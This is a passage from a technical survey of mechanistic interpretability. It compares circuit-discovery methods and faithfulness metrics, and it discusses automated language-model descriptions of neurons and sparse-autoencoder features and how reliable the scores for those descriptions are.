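Early work judged algorithms by how much the circuits they found overlapped with manual ones. This requires an existing manual circuit and repeats any mistakes in it. Overlap can also mislead when the circuits are right, because a few missing edges can matter more than many shared ones. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuit for naming a category (completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems") with the one for naming the country a capital belongs to. The two shared 58% of their combined nodes. The category circuit recovered 61% of the model's performance on capitals, but the capitals circuit recovered only 20% on categories.

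Faithfulness needs no reference circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define it as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is usually the logit difference, $N$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit with everything else patched, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything patched. If the full model scores 3.5, the fully patched model −0.5 and the circuit 2.7, then $f = 3.2/4 = 0.8$.

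A bigger circuit usually gets a higher score, so a single value of $f$ means little without the circuit's size. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness for circuits that keep from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and summarise the resulting curve in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best. The two measures differ when a circuit outperforms the full model, for example because it leaves out the negative heads. A circuit with $f = 1.4$ raises the CPR, but the CMD counts the extra 0.4 as an error. CPR is therefore more suitable for finding the parts that help with a task, and CMD for finding the whole mechanism.

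All of this depends on how the researcher switches off, or ablates, the rest of the model. Researchers can set activity to zero, to its average, or to its value on a contrasting prompt. Most prefer contrasting prompts, because zeros can push a network into states it never normally enters and break it for irrelevant reasons. Yet ACDC recovered two small artificial networks perfectly with zeros, and scored only 0.679 and 0.200 with activity from other prompts. On the Python task, zeros gave a larger and much less faithful circuit than activity from other prompts did. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that scores are very sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation. They conclude that a faithfulness score partly reflects the researcher's choices, because the ablation helps determine the task the circuit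 must perform. Faithfulness figures from different papers are therefore rarely comparable, and the 87% from the IOI study has no fixed meaning outside that study's setup.

### Models with known answers

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing algorithms on networks whose circuits they already know. *Tracr* (2023) is a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. The program might reverse a list, or compute what fraction of the letters so far are "x". Each component implements a known line of the program, so researchers know the correct circuit. The two artificial networks that ACDC recovered came from this compiler.

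Compiled weights look very different from trained ones, so an algorithm could pass this test and fail on a real model. *InterpBench* (2024) narrows the gap by training new transformers to carry out the same computation in the same components as the compiled ones, which gives more natural weights. It includes 85 such models, plus a model with 6 layers of 4 heads each that performs a simplified version of IOI.

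These models can reveal mistakes that faithfulness scores miss, but they are tiny and come from programs that people designed. *Tracr* acknowledges that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

### Results on a common benchmark

Mueller and colleagues tested the main methods on the same prompts and with the same ablations. The benchmark covers IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions (ARC), in models of up to 8 billion parameters. It also includes a purpose-trained IOI model in the style of InterpBench, for which the score is AUC. These are some of the results:

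| Method | Known circuit (AUC, higher is better) | IOI, GPT-2 small (CMD, lower is better) | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (CMD) | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B (CMD) | Hard ARC, Llama-3.1 8B (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow | too slow |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
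| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG-inputs did best on average across both CMD and CPR, but plain EAP beat it on some tasks. Methods that select whole nodes did badly because each node they keep adds all its outgoing edges to the circuit's size.

Oddly, real patching did worse than random on the known circuit, even though it measures each edge's effect exactly. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. It is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests edges one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once. So better approximations of single-edge effects will not necessarily give better circuits.

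The low CMD scores are less impressive than they look, because even a near-perfect score is very weak evidence about circuits small enough for a person to study. The score weights each size by the share of edges kept, so half of the area comes from circuits that contain more than half of the model. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 1% of the edges or fewer, but matched the model perfectly from 2% upwards, would still have a CMD of only about 0.014. ACDC's Greater-Than circuit, with 0.2% of the edges, is in the range where that method would recover nothing.

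A public competition in late 2025 produced some improvements. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight methods from three teams. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores from three versions of EAP and a slower method that learns which edges to prune. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this gave a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs. Nikankin and colleagues noticed that some edges help on one sample of prompts and hurt on another, so they recomputed the scores on many resamples of the data and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. They also replaced the usual greedy selection of edges with an optimisation over the whole circuit. Their CMD on IOI was among the best for several models, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B it was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 for plain EAP.

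A third team, Brunello and colleagues, scored entire paths from input to output. Their method reached a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small and 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5. Arad and colleagues see ensembles as promising, and the results support that, but the ensembles had scores for only two of the four models. Researchers still have no method they can trust on a new task without checking.

### A circuit for one prompt

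All these methods average over many prompts, which hides differences like those Franco and colleagues found within IOI. Most questions people ask a model also don't belong to a clear family of similar prompts. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) therefore look for the circuit behind the answer to a single question. Attribution graphs also explain single answers, but they trace features in a substitute for the model, while query circuits consist of the model's own components.

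The usual faithfulness score breaks down here. For one marketing question, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored −0.04, measured as the probability of the right option minus the average of the wrong ones. It scored −0.16 on the corrupted question, and a circuit scored 0.10. Because the first two numbers are so close, the circuit's faithfulness comes out at 2.15. Wu and Barez propose a bounded version,

$$\mathrm{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L(M) - L(C)}{L(M) - L(M')}\right|,\, 1\right)$$

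where $M$ is the model on the original question, $M'$ the model on the corrupted one and $C$ the circuit. This gives the same circuit a zero, which seems right for a circuit that favours the correct option when the model does not.

Finding the circuit for a single question is harder too, because there are no other prompts to average over, and averaging normally reduces noise in the gradients. On astronomy questions, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, a quarter of the model, before it did better than choosing edges at random. Wu and Barez noticed that a search on a paraphrase of a question sometimes found a small, faithful circuit when a search on the question itself failed. Their best-of-N method therefore generates many candidate circuits and keeps the best. On questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, circuits with 1.3% of the edges recovered about 60% of the model's performance on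 average. This suggests that the search method was the reason the earlier circuits were so large. However, the best of many candidates may score well partly by luck, so it would be worth testing such a circuit on rewordings not used to select it.

### Learning how to search

ACDC and EAP start from scratch for each new behaviour. Two projects from 2026 instead train a network to find circuits, in the hope that what it learns on some tasks will carry over to others.

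Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, train a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring parts of a graph. Their reason is that edges interact. If $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the effects of patching two edges separately and $\delta_{12}$ is the effect of patching both, the interaction is

$$I = \delta_{12} - \delta_1 - \delta_2$$

Take the two redundant heads from earlier, and let performance be $\min(a + b, 1)$ with $a = b = 1$. Patching either head to zero changes nothing and patching both costs 1, so $I = -1$. EAP scores both edges at zero. EAP-IG gives each of them some credit, but its separate scores do not show that one can replace the other. For small changes to the same input, Tan and colleagues prove that the interaction is approximately

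$$I \approx \Delta m_1^\top\, Q\, \Delta m_2$$

where $\Delta m_1$ and $\Delta m_2$ are the changes the two edges deliver and $Q$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the measure. First-order methods such as EAP ignore this term entirely.

Their system, Graph Circuit Learning, receives the activity and gradients on every edge and learns to predict which edges belong to the circuit. Training requires models whose circuits are known, so they used models from InterpBench and made 8 more. They removed 48 InterpBench models that repeated circuits found in others, and kept related programs from appearing in both training and test data. That left 25 models for training and 16 for testing. The median AUC on the test models was 0.946. It was 0.926 when no information passed between edges, so each edge's own features account for most of the performance. A different method that Tan and colleagues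 fitted separately to each test model reached 0.950.

The approach carries over to unseen programs, but the largest test model had 1,520 edges, about a twentieth as many as GPT-2 small. Nobody has a supply of correct circuits from real language models to train it on, and it is unclear whether training on small synthetic programs would transfer to those models.

Khadka's MechRL works on GPT-2 small itself and needs no correct answers. It uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that removes edges. At each step the agent can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut all remaining edges out of one component, or stop. Its reward is the change in

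$$\Phi = w\left(1 - \frac{k}{K}\right) - \lambda \max(0,\, \tau - f)$$

where $k$ of the $K$ candidate edges remain, $f$ is a faithfulness score based on KL divergence, and $\tau$ is now the target for faithfulness. The first term rewards small circuits, and the second imposes a heavy penalty if faithfulness falls below the target. Khadka trained one agent on twelve behaviours (four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and the Python task) and tested it on seven others.

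Without further training, the agent found circuits for the seven new behaviours with faithfulness between 0.826 and 0.997. For the six that researchers had already studied, these circuits contained most or all of the known components. A short round of extra training on each behaviour improved the circuits. The table compares the methods at a target faithfulness of 0.9. Where a method fell short, its actual value is in brackets. The last two rows show new behaviours, on which the agent had the extra training.

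| Behaviour | ACDC: edges | ACDC: model runs | EAP-IG: edges | MechRL: edges | MechRL: model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 | 1,123 | 2,528 |
| Greater-Than | 84 | 4,383 | 100 | 464 | 2,529 |
| Python documentation | 502 | 19,940 | 2,000 | 725 (0.89) | 2,448 |
| Opposite statements | 155 | 9,782 | 2,000 | 700 | 2,494 |
| Capital of a country | 113 (0.72) | 5,171 | 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) | 2,364 |

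ACDC finds the smallest circuits on most behaviours. EAP-IG takes very little compute but needs thousands of edges when a mechanism is spread out. MechRL is in between. Training the agent took about 600,000 runs, so it would have to replace ACDC on roughly a hundred behaviours to save that many. The extra training adds around 40,000 runs per behaviour, which is more than ACDC uses. Khadka says the method does not beat the existing ones, and presents it as evidence that a network can learn to find circuits.

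The agent also depends on EAP-IG, which first cuts the graph to 3,000 candidate edges. Khadka had to leave out induction because a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 small needed about 16,000 candidates. Induction is among the hardest behaviours for this kind of search, even though induction heads are the easiest components to detect with a simple score.

### What people still decide

As in the manual study, people choose the behaviour, the contrasting prompts and the measure. Mueller and colleagues point out that in IOI, replacing one of the names with a random name turns the task into choosing the right name over a random one. Producing the right name in the first place is a different task and may have a different circuit.

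People also choose how finely to divide the model. In the network that completes Python documentation, one head does two jobs at two positions in the text. Researchers working by hand discovered this by treating each position separately. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with one node per head to save time, so no threshold could have separated the two jobs.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) observes that explaining the circuit also still largely requires human analysis. For example, in an early use of ACDC on a new question, researchers studied how GPT-2 small chooses between "he" and "she". ACDC returned a subgraph that passed through token positions they had not expected to matter. They then had to check that the same path was active when the model ran normally, and work out what information it carried.

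## Can a language model describe what a neuron or feature does?

The circuits that ACDC finds and the dictionaries that SAEs learn don't come with descriptions of their parts. Autointerpretability uses language models to describe neurons and features, usually by following the same procedure for each one. A program collects texts on which the neuron or feature is active, one model describes what the texts have in common, and another model tests the description. The models don't choose any experiments in this procedure.

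### Descriptions for image neurons

Network Dissection could only label a unit with concepts from a prepared list. MILAN, introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), writes free-form phrases instead. For each neuron, it takes the 15 images that activate it most and marks the regions responsible. A captioning model then proposes phrases describing what those regions share.

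The most probable phrase is often too general, so MILAN favours phrases that people would use for these regions but rarely for others. It picks the description $d$ with the highest value of

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

where $E$ is the set of regions, $p(d \mid E)$ is the probability that a person would describe them as $d$, $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would use $d$ for any neuron at all, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. One real neuron responds to grass near animals, but not to other grass. Suppose the captioning model gives "grass" a probability of 0.10 for its regions and "grass near animals" 0.08, while for neurons in general the figures are 0.01 and 0.0001. The scores are −1.38 and −0.68, so the more specific phrase wins.

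MILAN still needed human-written training data, with three people describing each of about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models. On a version of AlexNet left out of the training, its descriptions scored 0.38 for similarity to the human ones, compared with 0.24 for Network Dissection's labels. It also made some odd mistakes, such as calling brass instruments noodle dishes. *CoSy* (2024) points out that the need for a dataset of human descriptions limits MILAN on other tasks.

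### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

A general-purpose language model can summarise texts without special training data. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their procedure has four steps, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarise:

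1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and keep the 20 on which the neuron is most active.
2. Give GPT-4 those texts, with the neuron's activity on each token rescaled to run from 0 to 10, and ask for a short description. In this role GPT-4 is called the explainer.
3. Give another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, only the description and some further text. It predicts the neuron's activity on each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activity. This is the simulation score.

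Suppose a neuron responds to "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The top texts might include "please don't stop the music" and "we won't stop until Friday". The explainer could reasonably write either "the word 'stop'" or "'stop' after a negation". The simulator then gets a new text, "Don't stop here, the bus stop moved". The numbers below are invented.

| Token | Real activity | Predicted from "the word 'stop'" | Predicted from "'stop' after a negation" |
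|---|---|---|---|
| Don't | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| here | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| , | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bus | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| moved | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first description has a correlation of 0.79, which is high for a description that misses half of the pattern, and the second has 0.97. If the test had used only texts that strongly activate the neuron, every "stop" would have followed a negation and the two descriptions would have scored the same. EleutherAI, a research group that later built a cheaper pipeline, used the same "stop" example in 2024 to argue that simulation scores broad descriptions too highly.

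Most of GPT-4's descriptions scored badly, with an average of 0.151. In its summary of the work, OpenAI reports that just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and most of those were not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and much lower for larger target models, which is a bad sign for a method meant to scale. GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than people did, although asking it to think of counterexamples and revise its description helped.

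The neurons themselves were part of the problem. Bills and colleagues wrote an explanation for a random direction in one layer's activity, shifted the direction to fit the explanation better, and repeated both steps. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the average neuron in that layer. Some of this gain is unsurprising, because the procedure optimises the score directly, but it also suggests that a short description can fit well if its target is not a polysemantic neuron. *NeuronScope* (2026) makes the related criticism that forcing several of a neuron's activation patterns into one description produces vague generalisations.

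### From neurons to SAE features

SAEs supplied many directions that were easier to describe. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced Delphi, an open-source pipeline for describing them. Delphi records each feature's activity over 10 million tokens of web text, then gives the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each. Markers surround the active tokens, and their strengths are listed after each excerpt. In the earlier study, GPT-4 received a long column of tokens and numbers. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that format harder for the explainer to use.

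Delphi also replaced the slow simulation score with easier questions. An SAE feature is inactive on nearly every token, so Paulo and colleagues argue that a description should mainly distinguish active cases from inactive ones. In detection, the scoring model gets the description and a few short texts, and decides which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are highlighted, and the model decides whether the feature is active on those tokens. For the "stop" feature, "we won't stop until Friday" is a positive case for detection. In fuzzing, highlighting "stop" is correct and highlighting "Friday" is incorrect.

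A description's detection and fuzzing scores can differ widely. The description of one Gemma 2 9B feature began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". It scored 0.90 for fuzzing, because the scoring model could recognise a highlighted "is" as correct. But it scored only 0.43 for detection, because such verbs are so common that the description did little to help the model decide which texts activate the feature.

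A fourth score, purity, starts from the feature's activity. A model rates how well each of a set of ordinary texts fits the description, and the program checks whether the texts with the highest activity are the ones that fit. Suppose the four most active texts are, in order, a fit, a fit, a miss and a fit, and nothing further down fits. The share of fits so far is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4 at the three fits, and the average of these, called average precision, is 0.92. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare all four scores:

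| Score | What the scoring model does with the description | Number reported | Level for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts activity on every token | Correlation with real activity | 0 |
| Detection | Picks out the texts that activate the feature | Accuracy or AUC | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the highlighted tokens are the active ones | Accuracy or AUC | 0.5 |
| Purity | Rates from 0 to 2 how well each text fits | Average precision when texts are ranked by activity | Depends on how common the concept is |

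By these tests, SAE features are much easier to describe than neurons. Paulo and colleagues tested each description on 100 texts that activate the feature, spread evenly from weak to strong activity, and 100 that don't. For the neurons they counted only the 32 most active ones on each token, which makes neurons easier to describe. The median accuracies were:

| What the descriptions are for | Fuzzing | Detection |
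|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random descriptions) | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Neurons, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| SAE features, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Neurons, Gemma 2 9B | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| SAE features, Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The choice of explainer mattered less, as long as the model was reasonably capable. On the Gemma features, descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and a human all had median fuzzing and detection scores between 0.74 and 0.76. Llama 3.1 8B's descriptions scored 0.70 on both. Asking the explainer to reason step by step did not significantly improve the descriptions.

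### Training the explainer

Transluce, an AI research lab, returned to describing neurons, but with models trained specifically for the task. Choi and colleagues described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate descriptions for each neuron's positive and negative activity.

Their main idea was to write many descriptions and keep the best. The explainer proposed five descriptions for one neuron in the last layer. One of them, "Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", scored 0.01, while another, a list of word fragments including "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", scored 0.86. The neuron responds to spelling, which is easy to miss when the texts are in several languages and on unrelated subjects.

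Scoring that many descriptions with an ordinary simulator would have taken too much compute, so Choi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict a neuron's activity on all tokens directly. They then generated 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons with GPT-4o-mini, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to produce the highest-scoring description from the texts that activated the neuron most. With 50 attempts per neuron, the trained explainer did as well as the original would with 150. For the final database, it generated 25 descriptions per neuron.

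On 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions had an average simulation score of 0.61, slightly better than a human expert's 0.55. The trained simulator might give higher scores to descriptions like those it was trained on, but the automatic descriptions also scored higher with an ordinary simulator, by 0.38 to 0.34. However, the explainer had 25 attempts, while the expert averaged three and could revise after seeing the scores. At 3.6 minutes per neuron, the expert would need about 14 years of full-time work to describe just the positive or just the negative activity of every neuron in the model.

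These good results seem to conflict with Delphi's poor scores for neurons in the base version of the same model, probably because the two evaluations cover different ranges of activity. Choi and colleagues wrote descriptions from the texts that activated each neuron most, then tested them on 20 more texts of that kind plus five random ones. Delphi's tests also include weak activity, where a neuron's behaviour is often much less tidy. Transluce acknowledges that its descriptions do not cover the full range, so a high score there means that the description fits the neuron when it is strongly active.

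### What a feature makes the model write

All these descriptions are about the texts that activate a neuron or feature, which may not reveal how it affects the output. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might prepare the model to capitalize the next word, or it might count sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons and found high error rates even among the most confident ones.

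Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, therefore asked what a feature makes the target model write. One feature they describe is active mainly on sentences about business and competition, but increasing its activity promotes words about war. Neither fact alone describes the feature well, but together they suggest that it promotes the idea of war in social and business settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

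They propose two ways to find such effects. VocabProj treats the feature's direction $v_f$ as if it were the final vector in the residual stream and calculates the logits it would produce:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

where $W_U$ is the fixed matrix that turns the final vector into logits. The explainer gets the 50 tokens with the highest values and the 50 with the lowest. This takes one matrix multiplication and no text at all. TokenChange instead runs the model on 32 random prompts, fixes the feature at a high value, and lists the tokens whose logits change most. It costs more but includes the effects of later layers, which VocabProj ignores.

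Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions against both the inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effect on the model's output. In the input test, a model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passes if the feature's average activity is higher on the first five. In the output test, they steer the target model with the feature and, separately, with two random features. A judge model then picks which of the three resulting sets of text matches the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

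On neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, descriptions based on top texts passed the input test 86% of the time, compared with 71% for VocabProj, 74% for TokenChange and 90% for Transluce's descriptions, which did best. The output test reversed the order. On SAE features from the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B, VocabProj passed it 57% of the time, TokenChange 55% and descriptions based on top texts 49%. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence usually worked best. For Gemma-2, combining them beat the best single method by 6 to 10 percentage points on both tests.

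Output evidence can also help when a model can't describe a feature from the text that activates it. EleutherAI asked Llama-3 70B to describe a feature that was active on assorted function words and punctuation, and Llama found no pattern. The tokens the feature promoted most were "her", "she" and "herself". After seeing that list, Llama correctly concluded that the feature promotes pronouns for a female subject. This description would score low on detection, because a scorer would have to work out from each text whether the target model was about to write such a pronoun.

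### The current standard and its errors

Researchers have not settled on one best pipeline. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists studies that differ in target model, explainer, source texts and scores, so most of the studies' results are not directly comparable. Of the pipelines above, Transluce's was the strongest on neurons in the input test, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues' combined descriptions are the best choice when the effect on the output matters.

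Researchers most often treat Delphi as the default for describing SAE features. Parkhamchuk and Payne, who worked on it in the autumn 2025 cohort of the research programme SPAR, call it the current standard. Delphi's one-pass descriptions of 27 features averaged 83.8% across three automatic scores, slightly above the 81.6% for an agent that could run its own tests.

They also checked Delphi's descriptions of 50 features by hand and found 19 inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the input when the feature was about the output. Three were unclear or far too long, including an 89-word list of dates and times that a person reduced to 14 words. Only two were plainly false, including "short substrings" for a feature that detected tokens ending in "u". Fifty features from one layer is a small sample, but the result suggests that Delphi's faulty descriptions are usually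 incomplete rather than invented.

### Prices and scale

Writing descriptions is now very cheap, but testing them costs far more. Paulo and colleagues estimated that a million descriptions by Llama 3.1 70B would cost about $200. Testing each one on 100 texts would cost another $5,900 with detection, $6,800 with fuzzing or $36,000 with the cheapest form of simulation. Earlier in 2024, EleutherAI had put the cost of interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for previous methods.

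Transluce spent $21,000 on its neurons, about 4.6 cents each, because it wrote and scored 25 candidate descriptions for each one. Human checks are much more expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), which studies neurons in vision models, budgeted about $2.20 for crowd workers to assess a single neuron description. These prices also exclude training the SAE, which the Transluce method doesn't need.

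### Searching a model by concept

At this scale, people mostly use the descriptions as an index. A researcher studying a behaviour can look up features by description instead of reading activating texts for thousands of them. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, began as a game in which volunteers wrote descriptions of GPT-2 small's neurons and voted on them. It now hosts automatically generated descriptions and lists fuzzing among the scores for them. EleutherAI and Neuronpedia released descriptions for SAEs with up to 262,000 features each, trained on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

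Transluce built a tool that searches for neurons whose descriptions are relevant to a user's question about a behaviour. It groups these neurons and lets the user strengthen or suppress a group. The tool found neurons described as biblical that were active on texts unrelated to the Bible. Choi and colleagues suggest this could point to a source of the model's errors.

Labels also let researchers survey a whole model. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used Delphi's method on features tied to particular languages. In Llama 3.2 1B, one English feature responded to conversation and storytelling, and another to formal or factual writing. The MILAN paper looked for neurons sensitive to faces in vision models trained on images with blurred faces, and deleted neurons that responded to written text to make a classifier more robust.

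### Choosing the examples and the test

The language model now names the pattern, but people still choose which examples it sees, and that choice can change the name. Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly with those based on examples from its whole range of activation. For one feature, the strongest examples led to the description "the concept of a buffer", meaning something that separates or protects. Examples from the whole range showed that the feature also responds to "buff" and "Buffy", and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93.

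For another feature, the wider sample led to a much worse description. The feature's strongest examples were plainly about food, often leftovers, and the description based on them scored 0.89. Given examples from the whole range, the explainer wrote a vague description about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54. The wider sample did slightly better overall, with a median detection score of 0.74 compared with 0.72, but no single way of choosing examples suits every feature.

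People also decide what counts as success. If the score only measures how well a description predicts activity, a correct statement about a feature's output may score lower than a worse one about its input. Van der Ben and colleagues found that smaller details, such as which texts the program happens to sample, affect the scores more than the design of the SAE does.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) treats every description as a hypothesis. The evidence for a description is weak if it comes only from selected examples, and moderate if the description predicts whether the feature will be active or inactive on unseen texts. Stronger evidence requires difficult counterexamples and a description that distinguishes the feature from similar ones. Delphi's standard tests provide only moderate evidence because they draw the inactive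 texts at random. Few random texts contain the word "stop", so a description that leaves out the negation would pass easily.

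## Do the scores for these descriptions measure understanding?

Researchers use these scores to choose between candidate descriptions, to train explainers, and to argue that one SAE is better than another. These uses only make sense if repeating the test gives a feature roughly the same score, and if a high score means the description is right about what the feature does. Both assumptions have problems, though they are worse for some scores than for others.

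### Repeating the test

In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues checked how far simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores depend on details of the pipeline. They studied SAEs trained on two models, the small Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual Apertus-8B, and changed one thing at a time:

- the corpus (two collections of general web text, Wikipedia, or computer code)
- the sample (five random draws of ten texts from the 100 that activate the feature most)
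- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording (the original description and three paraphrases)

They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation coefficient,

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between different features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between repeated scores of the same feature. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, the usual threshold for good reliability. Anything below 0.5 counts as poor. An estimate around zero, which can come out slightly negative, means that a feature's score in one run is no guide to its score in the next.

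| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Sample | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

(ICC for Pythia-160M / Apertus-8B.)

Rewording a description hardly changes its simulation and detection scores, but it does change its fuzzing score, so fuzzing scores must partly reflect wording rather than meaning. Every score was unreliable when the researchers redrew the sample. The average simulation score on Pythia-160M was −0.12 for one draw and 0.52 for another. For one feature, all five draws led to nearly identical descriptions about algebraic equations, yet the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection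 score was 0.65 every time.

Detection was the most stable score overall, though it depends on the corpus. Some of that variation is legitimate, since a feature may behave differently in prose and in code. However, scores also differed between the two collections of web text, where that explanation doesn't apply.

These results may underrate simulation. The prompt that van der Ben and colleagues published asks for one number per text, while the original method predicts activity on every token and so has many more points to correlate.

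The researchers also compared three SAE designs. On Pythia-160M, the design accounted for at most 2% of the variance in any score, while the sample and the corpus together accounted for 88% of the variance in simulation scores. The design's largest share was 15%, for detection scores on Apertus-8B, where the corpus accounted for 46%. These shares are approximate, and they come from one scoring model and one layer of each target model. Still, if a paper reports that one SAE beats another on a single sample from a single corpus, the difference could easily come from the choice of sample or corpus.

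### Stable averages, unstable rankings

The average score can stay the same from draw to draw while the highest-scoring features change, because some features' scores rise as others fall. For detection on Apertus-8B, the average over all features stayed between 0.599 and 0.604 in all five draws. Yet two draws shared, on average, fewer than one of their ten highest-scoring features, which is about what chance would give. When only the wording changed, the top-ten lists shared about nine features.

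This matters to anyone who uses the scores to select features, for example to steer a model or to include in a circuit. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that comparing the descriptions doesn't reveal the problem, because the descriptions stay similar while the scores change.

Part of the reshuffling probably comes from the small size of the test. With ten active and ten inactive texts per feature, detection scores move in steps of 0.05, which is about the typical difference between features. Many features will tie, and small errors will reorder them. A test with 200 texts, like the one Delphi's developers used, should rank features more reliably, but the study did not include one.

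### Why did the human experts come last?

A score can be repeatable and still reward the wrong descriptions. Parkhamchuk and Payne, who had judged 19 of 50 Delphi descriptions inadequate by hand, built an agent to fix the faults they found. It could write sentences that should or should not activate a feature, try to break its own hypothesis, and steer the target model. They also asked interpretability researchers to describe features with the tools on Neuronpedia, including prompt testing and steering. These are the average scores for 27 features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B:

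| Method | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The experts did far worse on detection and fuzzing, where a language model has to apply the description. They did about as well on the embedding score, which compares numerical representations of the description and the texts.

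The agent was also expensive, at $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. Describing a million features would cost $390,000 to $1.7 million, compared with about $6,100 for Delphi with detection scoring. The agent's descriptions scored slightly lower than Delphi's but were usually shorter and easier to read. The agent also corrected some of Delphi's mistakes. For example, Delphi had attributed one feature's activity to the preposition "on", but the feature responds to nouns about television.

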